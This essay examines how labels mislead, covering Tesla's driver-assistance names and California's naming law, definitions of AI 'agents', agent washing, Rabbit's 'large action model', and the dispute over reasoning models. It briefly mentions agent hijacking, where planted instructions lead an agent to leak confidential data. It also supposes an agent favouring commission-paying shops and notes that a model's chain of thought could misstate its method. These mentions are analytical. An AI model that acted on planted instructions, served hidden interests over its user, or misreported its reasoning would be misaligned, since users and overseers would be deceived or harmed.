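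Together, the two surveys suggest that a system's name shapes people's first guess about what it can do, and that advertising and the car's design matter at least as much once they own the car. Both surveys recorded what people said, not how they drove, so neither can show how often a name led someone to look away from the road.

### California's rule on names

Consumer Reports asked Tesla to drop the name "Autopilot" after a fatal crash in Florida, three years before the IIHS had any survey results (Insurance Journal, 2019). California's legislature passed a bill on the issue in 2022. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited concerns that manufacturers were "deceptively describing and advertising their vehicles", and listed a consumer federation and affiliates of the motoring organisation AAA among the bill's supporters.

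The resulting law, section 24011.5 of the California Vehicle Code, took effect on 1 January 2023 and imposes two duties:

- A dealer or manufacturer must give each buyer a distinct notice that names the feature and clearly describes its functions and limitations. The same duty applies when a software update adds the feature to a car.
- A dealer or manufacturer must not name or market the feature in language that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the car is autonomous, or that the feature can do something it can't.

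The law uses SAE's Level 2 to define a "partial driving automation feature," so a company can't avoid it by giving its product a new name. The duty to notify buyers is separate from the ban on misleading names, so an accurate notice does not by itself make a misleading name legal. The law does not require proof that any particular buyer was deceived.

### The case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses car makers and dealers, so it can stop a company from selling cars in the state. Its case against Tesla covered advertising from May 2021 onwards, more than a year and a half before the naming law, section 24011.5, took effect. In its announcements, the DMV said that Tesla violated "state law" but did not mention that section, so the case is not a clear test of the naming law.

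The California DMV first accused Tesla in 2022, arguing in a filing quoted by The Verge Today that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were more than brand names because they represented to buyers that the cars would operate autonomously. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) dates the accusations in the decided case to November 2023. It also cites Tesla's claim on its website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

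An administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they regulate, held a hearing from 21 to 25 July 2025. In a proposed decision on 20 November, the judge found both terms misleading and recommended suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. According to Electrek (2026), the judge wrote that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

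The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before its dealer licence suspension began. (Some press reports give 90 days, including the Associated Press story *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (ClickOrlando, 2026).) On 17 February 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

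Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the 2023 accusations. Buyers could once choose between Autopilot, Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving packages, but heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that the company now offers only the supervised system, for $99 a month. The new name still puts the claim first and the correction in brackets, but the DMV accepted that it makes clear a driver has to supervise.

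### Tesla's defence

Tesla sued to overturn the ruling on 13 February 2026, four days before the DMV announced that the company had complied. Tesla mainly argues that nobody could buy or use either system without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous" (Petrow-Cohen, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*, 2026). It also says that the DMV presented no consumer witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor (KFI AM 640, *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute*, 2026). During the DMV proceedings, Tesla had also argued that the department had known about the names for years.

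The 2019 survey shows that many people would start with a false belief that warnings must then correct, but it can't refute the argument about warnings because its participants never saw any. The survey of users is more relevant, since they had seen warnings and many remained overconfident. The most overconfident group drove Cadillacs, though, so the survey shows that warnings can fail but not that Tesla's names were the cause. An experiment that gave people the same warnings but different system names would address the dispute much more directly.

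Tesla's own marketing weakens the defence more than either survey does. Tesla told buyers that the system did not make the car autonomous, but also that it was designed for trips on which the person in the driver's seat did nothing. Even if the second statement described a future goal, it supported the more ambitious reading of "Full Self-Driving", and buyers had no simple way to tell which statement to rely on.

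What each buyer saw is also the central problem in a separate lawsuit by Tesla customers, who say the company misrepresented its cars as having the hardware needed for full self-driving. In 2025 a federal judge let thousands of Californians pursue the claim together. On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out that order because the customers could not show that all of them had seen the statement. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the court did not rule on whether the advertising was false. The drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Exposure would presumably be easier to prove for a product's name than for a sentence on a website, since a customer can hardly buy a product without seeing its name.

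### One system, two names

European regulators have pressed Tesla over the name "Full Self-Driving" while the company seeks approval for the system. The Dutch regulator approved the system in April 2026 and stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". Germany accepted the technology but urged Tesla to change the name, according to TechRadar's *Germany could force Tesla to ditch its misleading 'Full Self Driving' name*. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that by October, Tesla's European websites called the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", while the American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

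Comparing drivers on the two continents would be a poor test of the name's effect, because the version the Dutch approved is more restrictive than the American one, and roads and drivers also differ.

The names obscure the difference between Level 2 and higher levels of automation, and California's 2026 bill would have required the DMV to consider adding questions about it to the driving test. The bill passed the state Senate but has been on the Assembly's inactive file since 30 August 2026.

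### What carries over to "agent"

California's method of separating a product's name from its legal category would work for other software. The naming law applies to any Level 2 system, whatever its seller calls it, and forbids names that imply functions the product lacks. A similar rule could apply to a company that sells a scripted chatbot as an "agent". However, California was able to rely on an existing engineering standard, while legislators regulating the word "agent" would first have to define what an agent must be able to do.

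A scale like SAE's would be harder to write for agents, because driving is one task and an agent's task changes with every request. An agent may be reliable at booking meetings and unreliable at reconciling accounts, so users could not know from a single level when to check its work. The most useful part of the scale to copy is its focus on what the person must do. Telling buyers that they must approve each payment, for example, is more informative than calling the agent "autonomous".

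Modest names may also be safer for cars than for software. "ProPILOT Assist" correctly implies that the driver of a Level 2 system must stay involved, whereas "copilot" can understate the autonomy of a program that works unattended.

Errors are also easier to trace in cars than in AI agents' work. Police and insurers record crashes, and investigators can often establish whether a driver-assistance system was on. When an agent enters a wrong figure in a company's accounts, there may be no record of the error until somebody checks the figure. Heise online reports that Tesla was held partly liable for a fatal crash with Enhanced Autopilot engaged, in a judgment of $243 million. But crash records rarely show what the driver believed the system's name meant.

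## "Agent" and "action model"

A law against misleading uses of "agent" would need an agreed definition of the term, and researchers have failed to agree on one for more than thirty years. Companies sell both scripted chat windows and programs that work alone for hours as agents. More recently, companies also began using "large action model" before it had a settled meaning, and the best-known product sold under that name did much less than its maker had promised.

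### How "agent" became a noise term

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Brinnae Bent of Duke University traces the word's first indexed use in AI to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and two colleagues. They proposed building programs from parts that send each other messages. They described such a part as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script", whereas today a product that only follows a script is the standard example of a fake agent.

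By the 1990s, agents were fashionable in industry as well as in universities. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) cited a consultancy's forecast that the agent business would be worth $3.5 billion by 2000. *Intelligent agents*, their survey, opens with imagined future scenes, including one in which a digital assistant notices that a conference has accepted its owner's paper and starts comparing travel options unprompted.

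The computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings knew that their field had no agreed definition of "agent". Hewitt had recently remarked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed other AI researchers. Wooldridge and Jennings did not think this had to matter, since people could build useful systems without agreeing on a definition. But they warned that unless researchers discussed the issue, "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse.

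"Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice", a 1995 paper by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, distinguishes a weak sense of "agent" from a stronger one. In the weak sense, an agent works without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to changes around it, and takes the initiative. In the stronger sense, its designers also build or describe it using concepts usually applied to people, such as belief, intention and obligation.

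Neither sense excludes much. Some researchers of the time accepted agents "as simple as subroutines", the small reusable pieces of a program. And an observer can describe almost anything in terms of beliefs and desires. Wooldridge and Jennings cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who pointed out that one could treat a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is consistent but pointless, because most adults understand a switch well enough without it. Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that describing a system in terms of beliefs is useful when the system is too complex for a mechanical explanation to be practical. On that view, whether something is an agent depends partly on how well the observer understands it, so an engineer and a customer can disagree about whether the same product is one.

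Thirty years later, Bent found the kind of confusion that Wooldridge and Jennings had feared. Two papers at one AI conference had "agent" in their titles, but one linked several language models to make medical decisions, while the other trained simulated players by trial and error at tasks such as hide and seek. Researchers have also built competing tests of "agents" that measure different things, because each team has its own idea of what an agent is. The agreement Willison saw among engineers covered only people who build software on language models, not the whole research field.

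"Agent" also has an older meaning, which most technical definitions leave out, of someone who acts on behalf of another person, such as a travel agent or a lawyer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that the law of agency includes duties of loyalty and disclosure. One advocacy group, quoted by Bent, proposed "agentiality" for the extent of a system's authority to represent its user. A shopping program that finds and buys products could meet any of the usual technical definitions and still favour shops that pay its maker a commission.

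### Competing definitions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven influential definitions of an AI agent and found that all involve autonomy. The broadest comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A stricter 2023 definition from OpenAI researchers requires systems to keep taking actions that contribute to their goals over an extended period, "without their behavior having been specified in advance".

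Companies' definitions focus on what the language model decides. Anthropic describes agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". LangChain, which makes software for building agents, requires only that a language model "decide the control flow of an application", meaning which steps the program runs and in what order. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as software that can create "context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", which are settings where the same action can have different results.

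These definitions mostly differ in how much of the plan has to come from the system. Bent proposes one of the stricter ones, with three minimum requirements:

- The system's actions must change its environment in a lasting and observable way.
- It must pursue goals through multi-step plans, and adapt those goals to circumstances.
- It must keep track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next.

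By this standard a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, because it maps a home, plans a route and returns to its charger, but a simple chatbot is not, however well it writes. Bent treats language models with tools as a borderline case whose status depends on how engineers have set them up. Other researchers, including Andrew Ng, prefer a broader definition, and some worry that a strict one would exclude valuable work.

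### Three systems under three definitions

Suppose that an online shop uses three pieces of software and calls each one an agent.

1. A scripted support bot shows customers a menu and displays a prepared answer to whichever question they click. It contains no language model.
2. A refund system always works in the same order. It looks up the purchase, asks a language model whether the customer's message justifies a refund under the shop's policy, calls a payment tool if the answer is yes, and sends an email.
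3. A coding system receives the instruction to make the checkout page faster. It works for several hours, reading the shop's code, making a plan, editing files, running tests, and changing the plan when a test fails.

| System | Russell and Norvig: perceives and acts | LangChain: a language model decides the control flow | Bent: lasting effects, planning, and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted support bot | Yes, since it registers a click and displays an answer | No, since it has no language model | No, since it plans nothing and changes nothing |
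| Refund system | Yes | Just about, since the model decides whether the payment step runs | No, since programmers planned every step |
| Coding system | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it keeps track of its work between sessions |

The number of agents falls from three to two to one across the columns, though the software stays the same. The coding system is an agent on any definition, and only a very loose definition includes the support bot. The refund system is harder to classify. A small design change, such as always running the payment tool and having the model only fill in the amount, would exclude it under LangChain's definition too. It also has no loop, so it would not meet the definition Willison thinks engineers have adopted.

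Yet the refund system pays customers based on a language model's judgment, so a persuasive lie could cost the shop money, which is impossible with the support bot. A strict definition helps decide what to call a product, but a shop that applied its safety checks only to "agents" in Bent's sense would miss the refund system.

### Scales of autonomy

Several groups have replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale. Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face use five levels, based on how much the model controls the steps a program takes. The examples in the third column apply these levels to the shop's refunds.

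| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | The model drafts a reply and the program sends it |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | The model sends a complaint down the refund path or the delivery path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | The model chooses the refund tool and the amount |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | The model checks the courier's records, offers a replacement, and then pays a refund |
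| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, by writing and running new code | The model writes a program to find and repay everyone who bought the faulty product |

The shop's refund system is a router, because the model only decides which path the program takes. The coding system's level depends on its permissions as well as on what the model can do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, by which they mean systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding system that works on a sealed copy of the shop's software, and can't publish its changes, is within such constraints, so it doesn't seem to belong at the top level even though it writes and runs code. One that can publish to the live site may be outside them.

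Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define their levels by the user's role, much as the SAE's levels for cars depend on what the driver must do. The user is an operator at Level 1, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and, at Level 5, an observer. To show that the levels don't depend on ability, they describe one agent, with the same model and tools, handling the same request about the economic impact of generative AI at different levels.

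At Level 1 the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At Level 2 the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time. At Level 3 the agent plans and does the work, and stops to ask which areas to explore further. The user can pause it and send comments but may have no way to take direct control.

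Product names fit this scale badly. Feng and colleagues consider "copilot" apt for Level 1, where the user stays in charge, but they place OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser for its customer, at Level 2. On their scale, "operator" refers only to the human user at Level 1.

### Why autonomy and agency differ

Feng and colleagues distinguish "agency" from "autonomy," which many writers use as synonyms. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, so a system's agency is limited by the tools it has. Autonomy is the extent to which a system's designers let it work without the user's involvement.

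They illustrate the difference with a calculator. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, because it can do very little. But if it runs in the background all day, doing sums that nobody checks, it has a lot of autonomy. An agent that can browse the web, send email and run code, but asks its user's opinion before acting, has more agency and less autonomy.

An organisation that deploys an agent to handle refunds can reduce its agency by removing the payment tool, or its autonomy by requiring an employee to approve each payment. Removing the tool prevents mistaken refunds altogether, while the approval step depends on the employee paying attention. A buyer can't tell from the word "agent" on a product which limits apply.

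Kasirzadeh and Gabriel split the idea further into autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect the world), the complexity of its goals, and generality. They use these four properties to profile DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. A Waymo car, for instance, operates without a driver but does only one task. They warn that regulators who ignore such differences will restrict some systems unnecessarily and leave dangerous gaps in the regulation of others.

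Four dimensions are too many for a product name, and a single level hides important distinctions. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. These certificates are meant for other developers and other agents, so they would not help shoppers much. They could also go out of date quickly, since a developer can change an agent's autonomy level by removing a request for approval.

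### Agent washing

Gartner (2025), which advises companies on buying technology, names AI assistants, chatbots, and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed sequences of clicks and keystrokes) as products involved in agent washing.

Robotic process automation may be the hardest of these for a buyer to recognise, because it does act, filling in forms and moving records between programs. But it doesn't choose what to do next. In a demonstration it could look identical to an agent. The difference appears when something unexpected happens, such as a form with a new field, so a buyer can learn more by changing the task halfway through than by watching the vendor's prepared example.

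In June 2025, the consultancy Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of agentic AI vendors were real. Gartner has not made its method public. Its press release does not list the vendors or describe the test they had to pass, and it refers clients to a separate report. The release also gives no exact total, so the share of real vendors would be 6.5% if "thousands" means 2,000 and 1.6% if it means 8,000.

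ITPro reported the figure as just 130 real agentic AI products rather than vendors, which is a different claim because one vendor can sell several products.

A later survey provides only limited evidence of agent washing. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) reported that 45% of marketing-technology leaders with agents in trials or in use said vendors' agents did not deliver the promised business performance. Some of them may have bought relabelled chatbots, but real agents can also disappoint, and half of the leaders said their own organisations lacked the technical readiness to deploy agents.

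The estimate of 130 vendors is also old by the standards of this market. Anushree Verma, the Gartner analyst quoted in the June release, said that the models of the time were not mature enough to pursue complex business goals by themselves. Models have improved greatly since then, and a vendor can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting a better model to some tools. Many products that were agents in name only in 2025 could have become real ones by late 2026.

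Real agents aren't always the better purchase. Verma recommended agents for tasks that need decisions, ordinary automation for routine work, and assistants for looking things up. A shop might reasonably prefer a refund system that follows fixed steps to an agent that works out its own procedure, because employees can predict and audit every step. But if buyers treat "agent" as a mark of quality, the maker of a good scripted product has a reason to call it an agent, despite the risk of liability under advertising and securities law.

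### Rabbit and the "large action model"

Rabbit, a Los Angeles start-up, made the term "large action model" famous but probably didn't use it first. In an interview published on 16 August 2023, Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at the business-software company Salesforce, predicted that the next generation of AI assistants would use "large action models" to solve problems unprompted (Salesforce, 2023). Rabbit announced its own Large Action Model seven weeks later, on 4 October. Salesforce edited the interview page in 2024, so the wording may be later than the original interview, but Morrison, in *Large action models and the promise of true agency*, also dates a post by Savarese on the subject to 2023.

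Savarese was mostly renaming existing agents. In Salesforce's *Toward Actionable Generative AI*, he described language models that people had extended into agents and wrote, "I've come to call these agents Large-Action Models".

Rabbit claimed to have a new kind of model that would learn by watching people use apps and websites, then reliably repeat what they did, even if a page had changed slightly. Over time, the company said, the model would form a "conceptual blueprint" of the service behind the screen. Rabbit raised $20 million and built the r1, a $199 handheld device meant to carry out spoken requests such as ordering a pizza.

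After the r1's launch in January 2024, Forrester's *rabbit's r1 Personal AI Device (PAD)* reported Rabbit's claim to have built such a model, known as a LAM for short, but added, "we are not sure what that actually is". Fortune (2024) was less cautious, writing in May that the r1 was "putting LAMs on the map" and describing such models as an emerging type that turns language models into agents. At the time, the r1's action model worked with only four outside services.

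A week later, Android Authority's *The Rabbit R1 might be (somehow) sketchier than first thought* (2024) reported that three developers had accessed the servers behind the r1 and found no action model. One of them said the software relied on a "hardcoded list of locations" that told it where to click. If so, the r1 was doing something close to robotic process automation, and a redesigned web page would have broken it.

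Examining the r1 could not settle the matter because, according to TechRadar's *Rabbit denies that the Rabbit R1 is fundamentally just an Android app*, its software was effectively an ordinary app and the models ran on Rabbit's servers.

In *on Playwright*, Rabbit said that its model ran in a protected part of its system and sent commands from there to Playwright, a tool that lets programs control a web browser. Rabbit also said that each customer's apps ran in a separate, isolated space, which contained very little code because the company expected outsiders to get into it. If this is accurate, the developers may have searched a space that never contained the model.

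But Rabbit's other statements suggest that the label overstated what the system could do. In the same post, Rabbit says that a state machine, a fixed set of situations with rules for moving between them, can help drive most of what most consumer apps do. Rabbit's chief executive, Jesse Lyu, told Tom's Guide that the first system relied on a limited set of "recordings from people" (*I just tested Rabbit R1's next generation LAM*, 2024). Whether or not a trained model chose among those recordings, the r1 could not operate arbitrary websites, although the original announcement had suggested it could.

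The product later came closer to its name. On 1 October 2024, Rabbit released a test version of a system that takes a screenshot of a web page, uses a vision model to identify what is on it, and directs a script to click or type. People who bought an r1 at launch had paid for this ability months before it existed. Lyu's example for Tom's Guide was adding a 12-pack of Diet Coke to an Amazon basket. Each step took five or six seconds, so opening a site, dismissing a cookie notice and typing a search could take half a minute. When asked to write a poem in a word processor, the system produced about four pages of random letters and numbers. But it worked on sites that nobody had prepared for it, and Fortune (2024) reported in November that it could interact with any site. By 2026, Rabbit was describing a version called DLAM as a "general computer agent".

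### A technical meaning for "action model"

In December 2024, *Large Action Models*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, gave the term a clearer definition. It described a large action model as a language model trained to produce actions as well as text. When asked to buy a jacket, a language model writes a shopping plan, while an action model produces the clicks that complete the purchase.

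Wang and colleagues set out five steps for building one:

1. Collect examples of users' requests, the state of the software at the time, and the actions that fulfilled them.
2. Train a language model on those examples.
3. Test it on stored data.
4. Connect it to an agent program that gives it tools and memory and carries out its commands.
5. Test it in the real environment.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the process with an agent that operates Windows programs. Step 4 shows that even a proper action model needs the surrounding program to press the buttons. They acknowledge that an ordinary language model can also act through such a program. The difference is therefore in the training, which anyone with access to the training records could check. Wang and colleagues add that a specialised model can match a larger general one in its own field.

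Other researchers now use the term in much the same way. *Initial Steps in Integrating Large Reasoning and Action Models for Service Composition* (2025) also describes engineers training the model first and then connecting it to an agent. Salesforce has narrowed its usage too, and now applies the term to models that specialise in function-calling, which means producing correctly formatted requests that make other software do something. One executive had used the name for agents in general, and a start-up had used it for a product that may not have worked as claimed. In about a year, it became a fairly precise research term. That does not help people who first saw it in an advertisement, because the technical meaning can become more precise without anyone correcting their earlier impression.

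### How official texts treat agents

Governments have mostly avoided defining "agent". Raji and Bashir (*Towards Agentic AI Governance*, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed articles on how to govern AI agents and looked for official frameworks. They found only one specifically for agents, Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the government released at Davos on 22 January 2026. Neither the European Union nor the United States had one.

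Singapore's framework, as Raji and Bashir quote it, describes agentic AI as "systems that can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives". It also states that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent" and lists features that agents usually share, such as some degree of independent planning and the ability to act, for example by searching the web or creating files. This approach is sensible for guidance, whose readers only need to recognise the systems it covers, but it would be a weak basis for penalties because a company could dispute what "some degree" of independence means.

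The EU's AI Act does not define "agent". It covers software that infers its outputs from its inputs. The shop's scripted bot infers nothing, so it probably falls outside the Act, but the refund and coding systems are both covered. Singapore's description, which emphasizes planning, would instead group the refund system with the bot.

US standards work has concentrated on risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework is a guide for organisations that covers AI systems in general, including agents. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI systems, worked on the narrower problem of hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions that an agent then follows. Mitchell and colleagues cite the institute's work and give the example of an attacker who uses a hijacked agent to steal confidential information. A rule about hijacking does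 not have to define "agent", because it can apply to any software that reads outside text and can act on it.

Rules that treat agents as ordinary AI may overlook what is distinctive about them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that both the AI Act and the US framework, which sort systems by overall risk, would benefit from closer attention to the properties of agents. For example, the shop bought the coding system to speed up a web page, but with the same permissions it could alter prices or read customers' records, so its stated purpose is a poor guide to its risk.

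### Weak products oversold, capable agents underestimated

Critics of the word "agent" have mainly worried that it is used to oversell weak products. The buyer usually bears the loss, which is mostly wasted money and a cancelled project, and often discovers the mistake. Reviewers called the r1 clunky and unfinished within weeks of its release, and a company that buys a scripted bot as an agent will find out the first time a customer asks something that isn't in the script.

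Modest names can lead people to make the opposite mistake of treating a capable agent as a chatbot. By late 2024, Microsoft was offering customers autonomous agents through Copilot Studio. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 the ability to look at a screen, move the cursor and click, but kept the name that customers already associated with a chatbot. The mistake matters because an agent's wrong action takes effect before anyone reads about it, while a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it.

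Long tasks also give errors more chances to accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result, a four-step refund succeeds 96% of the time and a hundred-step coding task only 37% of the time. Real coding systems do better because they run tests and correct themselves. But the way errors compound explains why Mitchell and colleagues expect risk to rise with autonomy, and why a user who checks one sample answer, as people do with a chatbot, learns little about how a long task will go.

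Savarese, who has an interest in promoting agents, described the same danger in the Salesforce essay. He wrote that an agent that asks for confirmation too often is annoying, but one that asks too rarely might delete an important email or request an unwanted loan from the user's bank. He wanted a human to approve every critical action. That safeguard works only if the human understands that the software is about to do something, and a person who thinks of it as a chatbot may click "approve" believing they are only agreeing with a statement.

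Overselling probably affects more buyers, at least by Gartner's estimate. But underestimating an agent can do more damage per case, and that damage can reach people who never chose the product or saw its label, such as those whose private data a hijacked agent leaks.

A product can also be both oversold and risky. To operate customers' apps, Rabbit stored encoded copies of the cookies that kept them logged in. It described several layers of protection and said it had found no evidence that anyone had compromised its core systems. A regulator who correctly dismissed the first r1 as a fake agent might still have missed its access to users' accounts, which needed checking.

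## "Reasoning model" and the effect of labels on researchers

Engineers agree much more closely on what a reasoning model is than on what an agent is. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer, with rewards for correct answers. Letting the model write for longer takes more computation but tends to produce better answers. The dispute is over the word "reasoning", and most people on both sides are researchers who know how these systems work, so if the label can mislead them, technical knowledge offers little protection against misleading labels.

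### From a prompt to a product

The technique began as a way of phrasing questions. In 2022 researchers found that language models solved more problems when the user added a phrase such as "think step by step". Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* called the first commercial reasoning model a specialised extension of that "trick". Writing out the steps helps because each token (a word or part of a word) the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. After writing "47 × 30 = 1,410" and "47 × 6 = 282", a model only has to add the two results to calculate 47 × 36.

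Developers then trained models to do this without prompting. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe the process, using the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 as their example:

1. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check.
2. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing intermediate text and then an answer.
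3. The program checks the answers.
4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, adjusts the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.

The program checks only the answer, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through muddled reasoning gets the same reward as one that reaches it through coherent reasoning.

OpenAI made "reasoning model" a product class on 12 September 2024, when it announced o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results on the AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in America.

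| Model | Problems solved, one attempt | Problems solved, most common answer of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an ordinary model | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Sixty-four attempts added only four points to GPT-4o's score, while o1 beat it by 65 points on a single attempt, so most of the gain came from the training and the longer chains it produced, not from repeated guessing. The "83% against 13%" that Hou and colleagues' participants read in OpenAI's announcement matches the 64-attempt figures. But customers could only use o1-preview that day, which solved 45% of the problems on one attempt, so a buyer who understood the word "reasoning" could still have misjudged the product.

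By February 2025, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had released similar models, and researchers were soon writing about "large reasoning models" as a class. Alibaba's Qwen 3 has a setting called "enable thinking" that makes the model write longer responses.

The research behind the label was more careful than the label. LaCroix and colleagues point out that the 2022 paper that popularised chain of thought left it as "an open question" whether the network was actually reasoning, but its title says that the method "elicits reasoning". The label combines two claims, that the system solves hard problems and that the text it writes shows how it solved them. A model could solve hard problems while writing a misleading account of its method.

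### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, challenged the claim about hard problems. The researchers distrusted mathematics exams as a test because models may have seen the questions in training. They noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better. So they used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise by changing one number.

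| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs to another peg, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 when n = 3 |
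| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The team ran each model 25 times at each size, and a simulator checked every move. They compared models that write long chains of thought with closely related models that don't, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode.

On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both scored about zero on the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. Near the point of collapse, their chains of thought also got shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not help, which surprised the team because following a procedure should be easier than inventing one.

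Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, so length alone did not explain the failures. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few large River Crossing examples in training because they are rare on the web. They concluded that current methods might be running into "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

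Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came from the design of the test. Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.

Lawsen's best point was that some of the puzzles had no solution. Apple tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the puzzle is solvable only if the boat holds at least four people or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs, where k is the boat's capacity, so the limit for a three-person boat is five pairs. A model that correctly replied that the task was impossible would have scored zero. Apple's revised paper drops these cases but notes that most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves.

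The argument about output limits is weaker. Lawsen estimated that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens. Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves, or about 328,000 tokens, five times the 64,000 that Apple allowed. But eight discs need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and models were already failing there. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models choose to stop early, citing one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Apple answered that models typically made their first illegal move in the eight-disc puzzle at around move 40, which is a mistake rather than an early stop. Apple also removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit that no answer reached, and concluded that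 token limits were not the main cause of the failures.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They did very well, though Lawsen admitted running too few trials for a firm result. Apple replied to critics that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. Lawsen and Apple can both be right, since many programmers could write the program but would still make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves by hand.

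Small errors compound over many moves, as they do in an agent's long tasks, and could produce what looks like a sudden collapse. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would finish 31 moves without a mistake 73% of the time and 255 moves only 8% of the time. Apple tried to rule out chance errors by making DeepSeek's R1 always pick its most probable next token, and the collapse remained. But that removes only the randomness, because the most probable token can still be wrong. A constant error rate can't fully explain the collapse, since Claude went wrong earlier with 12 discs than with ten.

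Results from late 2026 count against the idea of a fundamental barrier. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) reports that in December Anthropic posted a paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles this decades-old problem with a counterexample. Because one wrong step invalidates a proof, these results show that AI systems can now produce long, exact arguments.

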